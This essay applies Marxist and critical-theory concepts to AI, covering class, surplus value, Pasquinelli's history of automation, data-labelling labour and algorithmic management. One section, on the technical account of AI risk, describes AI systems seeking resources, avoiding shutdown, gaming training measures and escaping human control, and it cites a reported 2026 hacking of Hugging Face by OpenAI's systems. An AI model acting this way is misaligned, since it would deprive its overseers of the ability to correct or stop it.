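# Class struggle and critical theory as frames for analysing artificial intelligence

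## What do Marxists and critical theorists mean by class, capital and critique?

Marxists, following the German philosopher and economist Karl Marx (1818–1883), explain a society by asking who owns its productive resources, who works with them and who keeps the proceeds. Critical theorists try to expose forms of domination and help end them. In the narrow sense, the term refers to the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers and social scientists who came out of Marxism and gathered around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in the 1930s. Writers in both traditions now apply their concepts to artificial intelligence (AI).

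A translation agency with ten salaried translators can illustrate these concepts. The owner buys an AI system that drafts each text, the translators correct the drafts, and each of them now gets through twice as many words a day. A Marxist starts from the fact that the translators neither own the system nor decided to buy it, whereas an engineer would want to know how good the drafts are.

### Class and labour power

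Marxists define class by a person's relation to the means of production, which are the buildings, machines, materials and software used to produce things, rather than by income or status. The agency's owner owns these, and the translators work with them for a wage. A software engineer at the company that built the AI system may earn several times what the agency's owner earns and still count as a worker, because she lives by selling her time. Some people do not fit neatly into one class. If the same engineer holds a large block of shares, she is both a worker and an owner. A freelance translator who has his own laptop and sells finished translations is more a small trader than an employee, at least until he can no longer compete without renting someone else's model.

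The agency buys labour power from its staff. Marx defined this in *Capital Volume One* (1867) as the mental and physical capabilities a person uses in producing anything useful. He distinguished this capacity from the work itself, just as the ability to digest differs from digestion. The agency pays for eight hours of a translator's ability to translate, but the number of good pages it gets depends on how the translator then works. Employers therefore have a continuing interest in how fast people work and in supervising them.

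Two conditions must hold before anyone can buy labour power, a person's capacity to work. The sellers must be legally free and sell it only for a limited time, since someone who sold all of it at once would be a slave. They must also have nothing else to sell, since a person with materials, tools and enough to live on could sell products instead. Marx stressed that the division between people with money and people with only their labour power came from a long history, not from nature. Money becomes capital, wealth invested to return as more wealth, only where its owner can hire such people. "Capital" therefore refers to a relation between owners and wage workers as well as a sum of money.

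Labour power has a price like any other commodity, and Marx tied its value to the cost of keeping the worker able to work: food, housing, raising the children who will replace her, and any special training, which for a translator may take years. He added that what counts as necessary also depends on custom and history, so this cost is not the bare minimum for survival.

Some current writing on AI uses class in this sense. In *Marx on AI*, the blogger Chris Dillow (2026) objects to authors who ask how "we" should use technology, because he thinks some capitalists will make most of those decisions with their own interests in mind. He has a point at least in the case of the agency, where the translators learned of the purchase after the owner had made it.

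### Surplus value

An example with invented figures shows where the owner's gain comes from. A translator at an agency works eight hours and produces 2,000 words, for which clients pay 13 cents a word, or €260. Of this, €20 covers the software, office space and electricity the work uses up. The remaining €240 is the value she has added, or €30 an hour. The first six hours cover her wage of €180, and Marx called this necessary labour. In the last two hours she adds another €60, which the agency's owner keeps as surplus value. On Marx's account she has not been cheated, because the agency paid the full price of her labour power, meaning her capacity to work. The surplus exists because a day's work adds more value than a day's labour power costs.

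Marx called the surplus an owner gains by lengthening the working day absolute surplus value. Relative surplus value comes from keeping the day the same length and shortening the part that covers the wage. Machinery makes this possible indirectly.

With the AI system, the translator produces 4,000 words in her eight hours, and software and other materials still cost one cent a word. Other agencies still need eight hours for 2,000 words, so the going price is still 13 cents. The owner needs twice as many orders and attracts them by charging 10 cents. The day now brings in €400. After €40 for materials and €180 for the wage, the surplus is €180, three times what it was, and the translator covers her wage in four hours instead of six. Marx gave a similar example in which a manufacturer doubled output while his rivals did not, and the surplus from a day's labour grew from one shilling to three.

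The advantage lasts only until rival agencies buy the same system and the price falls to match the new, shorter labour time, which in this example means 7 cents a word. The day then brings in €280, and once the owner has paid the €40 and the €180 he is left with €60, the same as when he began. Clients have cheaper translations, the software company has more customers, and no agency can afford to go back to working without the system.

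So one agency, or even the whole translation trade, cannot raise the general rate of surplus value by translating faster. Labour power itself has to become cheaper, and on Marx's argument this happens only when productivity rises in the industries that make what workers live on, or in those that supply those industries with tools and materials. If machinery of all kinds cut the cost of food, rent and clothing until €150 bought what €180 used to buy, employers in general could pay €150 without leaving the translators worse off. Five hours' work would then cover the wage instead of six. Faster translation contributes little to this because it has little effect on the price of the goods workers live on.

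Marx's model of relative surplus value also leaves out the more obvious way to raise surplus, which is to pay workers less than their labour power is worth. An agency would be doing this if it brought in the AI system and cut the day's wage from €180 to €150 while food and rent cost as much as before. Marx knew that employers made such cuts and thought them important in practice, but he wanted to show that surplus could grow even if every worker received the full value of her labour power. He also did not expect faster work to shorten the working day, since a translator who finished her old quota by lunchtime would be given a second one.

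This analysis assumes the labour theory of value, which holds that a commodity's value is the labour socially necessary to produce it. Most economists reject that theory. It matters heavily to whether a machine could itself add value and to how replacing wages with machines affects the average rate of profit. The example of the first agency to buy the system doesn't depend on it, because ordinary economics also predicts that an innovator gains temporarily until competition removes the advantage.

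### Forces and relations of production

The preface to Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) applies the same ideas to whole societies. The forces of production are what people produce with, including their skill and knowledge. At the agency, these include the AI model and the translators' command of languages. The relations of production are the arrangements of ownership and command under which people produce, such as the employment contract, the software licence and the owner's right to the finished text. Marx thought that property relations at first help the forces of production to grow but later become "fetters" on them, when an era of social revolution begins. He also thought that law, politics and philosophy rest on this economic structure and sooner or later change with it.

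A Marxist looking for fetters might point to the agency's archive of past translations. Every translator could work faster with it, but the agency keeps it private because it is worth money. The preface's theory of history is hard to test, however. Marx added that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, but he gave no way of telling beforehand when an order has reached that point, so the theory is compatible with both the survival and the collapse of capitalism.

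Many writers use the two terms for a more modest claim, that the same machine has different effects under different ownership. If the ten translators owned the agency together, they could work a shorter week instead of producing twice as much. But they would still be competing with everyone else at 7 cents a word, so the shorter week would cost them about half their income. The relations that matter therefore extend well beyond one firm, to the market in which it sells.

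### What makes a theory critical

Marx called his work a critique of political economy, and the Frankfurt School took the word "critique" from him. Max Horkheimer, who directed the school's institute, explained what he meant by it in his 1937 essay *Traditional and Critical Theory*. He described traditional theory as a set of linked propositions, a few of them basic and the rest derived, which researchers check against the facts. It yields conditional statements of the form "if a, b, c and d hold, expect q; if only a, b and c hold, expect r". He found the same pattern in physics, in sociology and in Max Weber's account of how historians explain wars. He thought such theory had helped industry grow and could also be useful in a more just society.

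He objected that traditional scholars take the facts as given and regard the use of their results as someone else's affair. They may care about politics, but as citizens, separately from their scholarly work. Critical theorists study society itself, the same society that pays for the research. They treat the division of labour and class differences as things people have made and could decide to change, and they distrust words such as "useful" and "productive" as the present order defines them.

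Suppose two researchers study the translation agency. The first measures words per hour with and without the AI system, counts errors and estimates how many jobs will be lost if the price per word falls by a third. The second can use all of these figures, but she also asks why a tool that halves the effort of translating threatens the translators, and why the agency measures productivity by words per paid hour rather than, for example, by how many readers understood the manual. Horkheimer said that critical thinkers accept the categories of economic life, because those categories do govern it, and condemn them at the same time.

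Critics might ask how anyone could find out that the second researcher is wrong. Horkheimer anticipated a version of this objection, the suspicion that thinking which does more than order facts must be an idle game, "half conceptual poetry". He replied that this suspicion assumes the separation of thought from social life that he wanted to overcome. He also argued that the aim of a reasonable society, one that meets the needs of all its members, is already present in human work, even if few people grasp it. His answer explains where the standard comes from more than how to apply it, so it would give little help to two critical theorists who disagreed about the agency.

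Three terms from these traditions come up constantly in writing about AI.

Instrumental reason finds efficient means to given ends without examining the ends themselves. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) argued that reason in the modern West had shrunk to this, and the Frankfurt School's arguments about technology grew largely out of that thesis. A manager who tunes the AI system for the lowest cost per word, and never asks what the translations are for, is using instrumental reason.

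Ideology means ideas that present one group's interest as the general interest, whether or not the people who hold them are sincere. The agency's owner may honestly believe that the new system frees everyone for more creative work. Calling that belief ideological is a claim about whose interest it serves, and the belief could still be true.

Fetishism is treating a power that comes from social relations as if it belonged to a thing. Marx introduced the term for commodities, whose prices look like properties of the goods but reflect relations among the people who make and exchange them. Someone at the agency who says "the software has cut our rates" makes the same mistake, because the owner cut them under pressure from clients and rivals. Dillow extends the point to AI in general: "Nobody works for an algorithm", only for the people who own and control it.

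### The working class as the agent of change

Marx and Friedrich Engels expected the change to come from wage workers, whose position would show them what was wrong with the system and give them an interest in ending it. Horkheimer was less sure, writing that the workers' situation is "no guarantee of correct knowledge". He argued that society divides workers, that their personal interests conflict with their interests as a class, and that the surface appearance of the world misleads them. He scorned intellectuals who merely admired the proletariat, because he thought they left it weaker than it needed to be. In 1937 he still wanted the theorist to work in unity with the oppressed class, even if that meant opposing what most of its members thought at the time.

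According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), the German workers in whom Marx's followers had placed their hopes lacked revolutionary consciousness and soon turned to fascism in the economic crisis. The Frankfurt School therefore drew on Sigmund Freud's psychology and studied the family and mass culture to find out why people support politics that seem to run against their interests. Marxists who stayed closer to Marx kept focusing on the workplace.

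The disagreement leads to different questions about the agency. A Marxist in the older sense asks what the translators could do, for example whether they could strike and whether the AI system has made a strike easier for the agency to withstand. Someone trained on Horkheimer would first ask why the translators might not want to strike. The senior reviser whose job is safe, the freelancer hoping for overflow work and the junior who enjoys the new tool may not see themselves as one class.

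### The technical account of AI risk

Technical accounts of AI risk start from how developers train systems and how those systems then behave. Training adjusts a model so that its behaviour scores well on some measure, but no measure captures everything its designers wanted. If the agency's system learned from raters who liked smooth sentences, it may produce a smooth sentence when it should have flagged an ambiguity in the original. Developers can observe behaviour far more easily than they can inspect what produces it, so a highly capable system might come out of training with goals they did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment. Most long-range goals are easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and harder to reach after a shutdown, so a system that plans well has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, almost whatever its goal. If the system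 were capable enough, people might no longer be able to correct or stop it, which the literature calls loss of control. None of this requires malice or consciousness. Researchers have documented the first step, in which systems score well in unintended ways, many times, but how far the later steps describe real systems is still in dispute.

That argument doesn't depend on who owns the model. Ten translators who trained one for their own cooperative would face the same problem. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea of fetishism. Dillow cites the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's systems as a case of a product confronting its makers as an independent power, but then calls AI's apparent control an illusion with the owners behind it. On the technical account, the systems' independence may be real and may surprise the owners too.

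### Who uses these frames

Most of the sustained work is academic. Liu (2025) draws on Marx and the economist David Ricardo to ask whether AI implies a future without work. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), introducing a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on ideologies of AI, argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Outside universities, socialist party newspapers and independent Marxist magazines also cover AI. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism*, for example, discusses the dispute between "doomers", who fear that AI could end biological life, and optimists, who point to its medical uses. Trade unions use parts of the analysis, usually without Marx's terms, when they bargain over who decides on new software and who gains from it. Some AI safety researchers borrow individual ideas,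 notably the comparison between a firm that pursues profit and a machine that pursues a badly chosen goal.

In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren (2024) tried to measure how much attention academic criticism of AI gives to class. In June 2023 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for items whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with a critical term such as "marx", "capitalis", "feminis", "racis" or "decolonial", or used the phrase "critical AI studies". The search returned 1,212 items. One researcher did most of the sorting by hand, in random order, and excluded items that used AI only as a tool or mentioned it in passing. The team also dropped texts that they could not obtain or that were not in English, which left 300 articles, about 2.6 million words. Software then grouped the articles into six clusters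 by similarity of vocabulary. Two clusters, totalling 95 articles, centred on capital, labour, power and surveillance, and the team compared these with the rest.

| Word or word stem | Average uses per article, the 95 articles | Average uses per article, the other 205 |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 22.91 | 6.28 |
| Marx | 5.73 | 1.89 |
| surplus | 1.27 | 0.11 |
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |
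| raci- (racial, racism) | 7.84 | 7.36 |
| coloni- (colonial, colonialism) | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |

Ericson and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary of class and capitalism is largely confined to its own subfield, while gender, race and colonialism appear more widely across the field. Their counts support this for gender and race, but not obviously for colonialism, because words about colonialism are more than three times as frequent in the articles on capital and labour as in the others.

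Some of the contrast follows from the method. The software formed the clusters from word frequencies, so the clusters were partly bound to differ in word frequency, as the authors acknowledge. They also acknowledge some circularity in the search terms. The printed search string does not include "class", "labour" or "worker", so the corpus would probably have missed an article about warehouse algorithms if its abstract did not use "capitalism" or a similar term. "Class" is also hard to count in this literature because in machine learning it means a category that a program sorts things into.

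The authors, who want class analysis to enter the mainstream of AI research, also read the titles and abstracts of the 95 articles and looked more closely at some of the texts. They found that many of the articles start from Marxist theory and apply it to AI as a case, and they warn that such work may lack empirical grounding.

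## Did AI grow out of the division of labour?

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, has made the most ambitious attempt to tie Marxist theory to the technical history of AI. In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli (2023) argues that the design of machines, including AI, comes from a division of labour that already existed. He calls this the labour theory of automation and contrasts it with the usual story, in which AI researchers try to reproduce the intelligence of the brain. His case is strongest where it begins, with a French project to calculate logarithms.

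### De Prony's clerks and Babbage's engines

In the 1790s the mathematician Gaspard de Prony had to produce a vast new set of logarithmic tables for the French government. Surveyors and navigators relied on them because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. De Prony borrowed his method from Adam Smith, who had argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a workshop makes more pins when each worker does one step. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and instructions, and sixty to eighty clerks filled in the tables. The clerks only added and subtracted. Most knew no other arithmetic, and they made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

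The method of differences made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 have gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. To find the next square, a clerk adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. He never multiplies, and he doesn't need to know that he is calculating squares. Logarithms don't follow such a rule exactly, but one comes close enough over a short stretch of the table. The people above the clerks worked out where each stretch began and how long it could safely be.

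The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that a machine could do the clerks' part. Tarnoff (2025) recounts in *The Labor Theory of AI*, a review of Pasquinelli's book, that Babbage began designing his steam-driven Difference Engine in 1819. The British government funded the work because its merchant and naval fleets needed reliable tables, but gave up in 1842, when only a small prototype had been built. Babbage had by then moved on to the Analytical Engine, a programmable general-purpose computer that he never built. In 1991, London's Science Museum built a later version of the Difference Engine from his drawings, and it worked.

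Babbage drew two principles from workshops and de Prony's tables, and published them in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). The one about design is the original form of the labour theory of automation. According to this principle, dividing work into steps "suggests the contrivance of tools and machinery", because once each step needs only a simple tool, an inventor can join the tools and drive them all from one source of power.

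The other concerns wages, and writers now call it the Babbage principle. A person who makes a whole product must be skilled enough for the hardest step, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy steps. Dividing the work lets the employer buy only as much of each grade of skill as the work needs.

Suppose a job at the translation agency takes ten days: two days of expert work on legal terms, three of ordinary translating, and five of typing up and checking numbers. An expert earns €240 a day, a translator €180 and a clerk €100. If experts do everything, the wages come to €2,400. If the owner gives each task to the cheapest person who can do it, the wages come to €480 + €540 + €500 = €1,520. The owner saves €880 although nobody works any faster. Smith had attributed the gain from dividing work mainly to speed and practice, but Babbage showed that dividing work would bring a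 gain even without them.

The two principles can conflict. Before the owner divided the job, software that did the typing and checking would have saved five days of an expert's pay, or €1,200. Afterwards it saves only €500. Dividing the work makes the software easier to design but reduces the savings from buying it, so Babbage's principles alone are not enough to predict when an employer will automate.

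### Machinery as knowledge and as command

Marx read Babbage closely. In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857–58, he remarked that most machinery comes from the division of labour, which makes workers' operations more and more mechanical until a mechanism can take their place, rather than from applying scientific laws. Pasquinelli relies heavily on this remark, but in the same passage Marx described another route, in which large industry is so far advanced that capital presses the sciences into its service and invention becomes a business. In *Capital* he added that machine production frees engineers from the old division of labour, because they can analyse the process itself instead of fitting each step to a worker's hands. A modern AI laboratory looks more like this science-based industry than like Babbage's workshop.

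The "Fragment on Machines", a section of Marx's *Grundrisse* named by later readers, describes a factory in which the worker mostly watches over and regulates the machinery. The skill now lies in the machine, which acts on the worker as a power belonging to someone else. Marx described machinery as an accumulation of the knowledge and skill of the "social brain", and used the English phrase "general intellect" for the social knowledge built into it. He used the phrase only once, in notes he never published. In the 1990s the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno widened it to include knowledge that exists in people and their communication as well as in machines. This wider meaning helps explain why the Fragment is popular among writers on AI, since developers train language models on such knowledge and communication and then keep the models in private data centres.

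In *Capital*, Marx also called machinery "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes". The Italian Marxist Raniero Panzieri developed this idea in a 1961 essay on the capitalist use of machines. He argued that machinery and factory planning were themselves means of command over workers, so a change of owner would not be enough. He was replying to the many on the Italian left who regarded technical progress as neutral and objected only to who benefited from it. His argument also counts against the more modest view that the same machine has different effects under different ownership. For example, if the ten translators bought the agency, they would still have software designed to time them.

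His ally Romano Alquati studied the factory of Olivetti, an early computer maker, together with its workers. Pasquinelli (2025) explains in *Vectors for Workers* that Alquati noticed workers constantly making small judgements and measurements that give the product its value. He called these "valorising information" and distinguished them from the "control information" that managers collect to direct production. A translator who corrects an AI draft supplies valorising information, and the software company may use her corrections to train its next model.

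In the United States, Harry Braverman centred *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which gave the Babbage principle its name, on the division between thinking and doing. He analysed the scientific management of Frederick Taylor, an engineer who wanted "all possible brain work" removed from the shop floor. Managers were to gather the workers' traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules, then move planning into a separate office and use what they alone now knew to prescribe each task in detail. Braverman concluded that most workers would lose skill as the few who planned gained it.

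The historian David Noble later studied a case more relevant to AI than Taylor's stopwatch, the automation of machine tools after the Second World War. Engineers had two ways to do it. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made a part once while the machine recorded his movements. In numerical control, programmers in an office calculated the movements instead. Noble argued that managers favoured numerical control partly because record-playback left the skill, and hence some power, with the machinist. Tarnoff notes that Noble also found other motives, including a fascination with automation and a fear of falling behind competitors. Training an AI system on human examples is closer to record-playback, but a developer can use the finished work of millions of people without needing any one of them to produce more.

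### From Babbage to the perceptron

*Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master*, a favourable review by Levant (2023), describes Pasquinelli's first example, a Hindu ritual from long before Babbage in which participants build an altar by following fixed steps. Pasquinelli uses it to argue that algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures, existed as social practices before anyone wrote them as mathematics. He then uses Babbage to show how a procedure that people carried out together became a machine.

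A Victorian factory owner could see the whole shop at a glance, which is the "eye of the master" in the book's title. In the concluding chapter, *The Automation of General Intelligence*, Pasquinelli (2023) argues that such oversight became impossible as the division of labour spread across countries. Managers turned to telegraphs, telephones and eventually computers. He likens an early computer program to an assembly line, because both follow fixed rules in a fixed order. Such rules fail in a market or a brain, where many parts act at once. Tarnoff illustrates the difficulty with a driver who can write down exact directions to a friend's house but not how to drive.

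After the war, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, looked for systems that could organise themselves. Pasquinelli identifies an unexpected source for their work, the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek had argued that prices coordinate knowledge that no planner could collect. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), he similarly described the mind as an order that arises from connections among nerve cells without a central director. In *The Eye of the Master*, a review for an Italian journal of science and technology studies, Marziali (2025) notes the irony that Hayek thought no calculating machine could match the complexity of a market.

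The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt acknowledged a debt to Hayek when he introduced the perceptron in 1957. The US Navy funded him because it hoped to recognise enemy ships automatically. In simplified form, a perceptron turns an image into a row of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the answer is "ship". After a wrong answer, training adjusts the weights slightly to bring the result closer to the right one. Each image can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions, and training moves a boundary through that space until the ships lie on one side of it.

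Pasquinelli traces this geometry to psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, in which Rosenblatt had trained. Psychometricians also treated each person's test scores as a point in such a space. Charles Spearman claimed to find in the scores a single factor of "general intelligence", and employers, schools and the army used such tests to rank people. Pasquinelli concludes that AI began by automating a measure of mental labour, much as Babbage had automated calculation. He calls today's large models the "automation of automation", because a model trained once can take on many tasks and engineers no longer need to design a separate machine for each kind of work.

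The link between Spearman and the perceptron is weaker than the one between de Prony and Babbage. Babbage mechanised the same sums that the clerks had done. Spearman's technique looks for a hidden cause behind correlated scores and has no right answers to learn from, whereas Rosenblatt's machine learned by correcting its errors on labelled examples. The statistician Ronald Fisher had used the same kind of boundary as the perceptron in 1936, to tell iris species apart by their petals and sepals. He published the method in a journal of eugenics, which supports Pasquinelli's broader point about the links between these statistics and eugenics, but his example did not involve mental labour. Rosenblatt also presented the perceptron in 1958 as a model of how the brain stores and organises information. Pasquinelli accepts that theories of the brain inspired Rosenblatt, but considers the resemblance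 superficial.

### Does a language model automate a division of labour?

De Prony knew every step before his clerks began, but the developers of a language model do not break the writing of a contract or the translation of a manual into steps. They collect an enormous amount of text, have the model predict what comes next at each point, and adjust its billions of internal numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. The agency's archive holds originals and finished translations but no record of how the work passed between expert, translator and clerk, so a model trained on it might get from one text to the other by steps that no translator ever used.

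Pasquinelli grants much of this. In his part of Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini's *AI at Work* (2024), he writes that AI emerged as a general system that can model very different kinds of work, not by imitating a specific division of labour. He regards this as the culmination of the labour theory of automation, though it could equally count as a departure from it. Babbage's principle was informative because it tied the form of a machine to the form of a particular job. In *Vectors for Workers* Pasquinelli goes further and states that "All knowledge is a division of labour at large", which would mean that any machine that learned anything confirmed the theory.

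He tends to conflate two claims. Language models plainly depend on other people's work, since they are trained on the writing of millions of people. But there is little evidence for the other claim, that the models' design copies the way those people organised their work. Some systems don't even depend on human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Developers now also train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and this training rewards whatever steps lead to a correct answer.

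The labour theory fits the preparation of training data much better. To build ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind the image-recognition breakthroughs of the 2010s, researchers chose the categories and split the labelling into tiny tasks for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, an arrangement like de Prony's. Systems trained on those labels could then sort pictures themselves. As in Babbage's account, the division of labour came first and a machine then took over part of it, but the form of the neural network came from elsewhere.

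Tarnoff raises another problem with comparing AI to the factory. An owner in Babbage's time gathered workers under one roof so he could watch them, and Babbage could have explained the purpose of every wheel in his engine. The companies that build language models know how they train them, but not in any detail how a model arrives at a given answer. "Not even the master can see inside," Tarnoff writes. He compares attempts to interpret the models to reading the entrails of sheep. This is unfair, because researchers have found internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, and have changed a model's answers by strengthening or weakening them. But their understanding is still partial, and this matters for Braverman's account. Taylor's managers gained power by turning workers' skill into rules that the managers could read. An AI company can own a skill without knowing the rules, so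 its advantage rests on controlling access to the model and the computers that run it.

### The reviewers and Pasquinelli's reply

Tarnoff also thinks Pasquinelli overstates how far the wish to discipline workers shaped computing. In the 1940s, governments paid for computers to break codes, aim artillery and design the hydrogen bomb, and companies later adapted them. To show that the management of labour was central, Pasquinelli would have had to examine how computers changed work in the twentieth century, but he moves straight from Victorian industry to American AI researchers.

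Kohlbry (2024) had already made a similar complaint in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*. He objects that the book's second half turns from labour to the history of ideas and media, and that its account of the perceptron does not show concretely how relations of production drive technology. Marziali is more sympathetic, but finds the practices of workers and their movements missing from the book and wonders whether its theory would hold up against everyday histories of use. New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines* raises a different doubt from within the left, that pointing to the labour behind AI "falls somewhat flat" when machines can follow ordinary instructions and write fluently.

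Pasquinelli answered Kohlbry within two weeks in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*. He says that he never set out to write an ethnography of workers. He wanted to show that working people's cooperation is a source of technical knowledge, which historians usually credit to science or lone inventors. He also suspects Kohlbry of preferring a rival theory, in which money and commodities, rather than the organisation of work, shape people's thinking and technology. He may be right about Kohlbry's preference, but that does not answer the question about the perceptron.

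In the reply, Pasquinelli warns that scholars often begin a hypothesis with an analogy between two structures, but that the finished argument should not rest on one. This is a good test for his own theory. His example is Franz Borkenau, who claimed in the 1930s that seventeenth-century mechanical philosophy grew directly out of the division of labour in workshops. The economist Henryk Grossmann objected that Borkenau had left out the machines that connected the two. Yet in the 2025 lecture Pasquinelli asserts a "structural isomorphism", or sameness of form, between labour, automation and the commodity. He supplies fewer links between the office and the neural network than Grossmann asked of Borkenau.

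### Four kinds of explanation

The lecture, *Vectors for Workers*, also makes the theory less dependent on labour alone. Pasquinelli sorts explanations of automation into four families. Standpoint theories start from social conflict, as when employers mechanise to break a strike. Labour theories, including his own, explain a machine's design by how people had divided the work. Metric theories hold that instruments for measuring work turn into machines or suggest their design. Pasquinelli's earlier example was the factory clock, which he believes influenced the Difference Engine. Value theories explain which machines capitalists choose, whatever their origin. The historian Andreas Malm, for instance, argues that British mill owners switched from water power to steam, though steam was not cheaper, because it let them move to towns where they could find and discipline workers.

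These explanations conflict less than their labels imply. At the agency, a value theory might explain why the owner bought the AI system, and a standpoint theory why he bought it after a dispute over pay, but neither would explain how the system translates. Pasquinelli hopes to merge all four into one theory and says that nobody has yet done so. For reasons of space, he leaves out theories that treat the state as the main driver of technology, and he mentions in a footnote that some scholars think war only speeds up existing technologies. Tarnoff's objection deserves a fuller answer, because the US Navy funded the perceptron.

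The lecture's most technical proposal can give misleading results for actual models. Pasquinelli suggests that the ratio of a model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) to the size of its training data could indicate how much living labour has become "dead labour" in a machine. But if developers train a model of the same size on ten times as much human writing, the ratio falls to a tenth, even though more people's work has gone into the model.

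Pasquinelli also draws a political conclusion, which Levant contrasts with that of the media scholar James Steinhoff. Steinhoff argues that the purpose of AI is to control workers and extract surplus value. Pasquinelli doesn't dispute this, but thinks that workers could reclaim a technology that came from their collective knowledge, as cooperatives once did with factories and machinery. The claim to a share in AI doesn't need his history of the perceptron, since it rests on the writing, pictures and corrections that people supplied. It is harder to see how they could use a language model without also owning the data centre that runs it. Nineteenth-century cooperatives didn't face this problem because they could buy their own looms.

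## How does AI change work and workers' bargaining power today?

AI companies own models and data centres, but they also depend on people paid to label, rate and correct text and pictures. For other workers, AI software assigns their shifts or does part of their job. In each case, the class account predicts that owners will use AI to get more work for the same money and to make individual workers easier to replace. Workers' bargaining power depends largely on how hard they are to replace, because it reflects how much a worker's departure would hurt her employer compared with how much it would hurt her.

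### The labour that makes AI

In late 2021 OpenAI wanted a filter to stop its language models from producing descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hatred. To train it, people had to read and label examples of such text. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023, using internal documents and payslips, that OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, and agreed to pay $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama's labellers in Nairobi took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on their rank and targets. They told Perrigo that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some more than a thousand words long. Sama said that they read 70 passages a shift and could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits and supervisors. It ended the work in February 2022, months before the contracts were due to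 expire. Some labellers lost their jobs, and others moved to tasks without the monthly bonus for explicit material.

In *Capital*, Marx called this kind of arrangement the subletting of labour, in which a middleman keeps the difference between what the capitalist pays and what the worker receives. The gap between $12.50 and $2 is not a measure of surplus value, though, because nobody outside Sama knows how much of it went on costs. Whether or not Marx's theory of value is right, the arrangement also meant that the labellers' employer, Sama, could not raise the budget, which OpenAI set along with the task.

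A Kenyan court has had to decide whether workers at the bottom of such a chain can sue the company at the top. Sama's staff in Nairobi also moderated content for Meta, checking Facebook posts for violence, abuse and other banned material. Sama closed that operation in 2023, and 185 former moderators sued both companies and the contractor that took over the work. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the case against it could go ahead. According to medical reports filed that December, more than 140 of the claimants had post-traumatic stress disorder. They had volunteered for assessment as part of a lawsuit, so the figure does not show how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

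The same structure exists in rich countries. In September 2025 Varsha Bansal reported for *Wired* on American workers who rated and rewrote answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. Google had outsourced the work to GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, which hired some raters directly and others through further contractors. The direct employees earned $28 to $32 an hour, and the others $18 to $22 for the same work. Some raters joined the Alphabet Workers Union and compared their pay. GlobalLogic then laid off more than 200 raters, and two workers complained to the federal labour board that the company had retaliated against them. Google replied that the raters' employers were responsible for their working conditions, much as Meta had tried to disclaim responsibility in Kenya.

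Some data work is well paid. AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and mathematicians to write and grade difficult examples, sometimes for more than $100 an hour. These specialists are scarce and have other ways to earn a living. Moderators in Nairobi have fewer alternatives and have responded mainly by organising. More than 150 of them voted to form a union in May 2023. In 2025, Kenyan data labellers founded an association, and moderators' unions from several countries set up an alliance. But the companies that buy this work can leave quickly. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, cut off its Kenyan workers in March 2024.

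### Software as a manager

Researchers use the term algorithmic management for software that does part of a supervisor's job, such as assigning shifts, monitoring work, rating people or setting their pay. The software can be simple. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers, published in 2025, about 90% of the American managers said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with about 40% in Japan.

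*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns et al., 2025) comes unusually close to measuring how algorithmic pay-setting affects the division of income between a company and its workers. It analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain, who used data-protection law to obtain their records. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing there, under which an algorithm sets the driver's pay for each trip separately from the passenger's fare. Uber's median share of the fare then rose from about 25% to 29%. Drivers' average hourly earnings before costs fell from about £22 to £19 after inflation, and they spent more time waiting for jobs.

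The drivers volunteered their data and the study had no comparison group, so growth in the number of drivers may explain part of the fall in hourly pay. It explains Uber's larger share of each fare less convincingly. These drivers own their cars, so they do not fully fit Marx's definition of the working class, but they could not see or negotiate the rule that set their pay.

Evidence on monitoring and scheduling is harder to reconcile with the idea that managers adopt these systems because they are profitable. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people and found that electronic monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation with stress (0.11). In an experiment at the clothing chain Gap in 2015 and 2016, Joan Williams and her colleagues had 19 stores give staff steadier and more predictable shifts while nine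 others carried on as before. Sales in the 19 stores rose by 7% relative to the others. If last-minute scheduling costs a retailer money, its managers may value control for its own sake, as Braverman's followers would suspect, or they may not have noticed the cost.

### A target of twice the output

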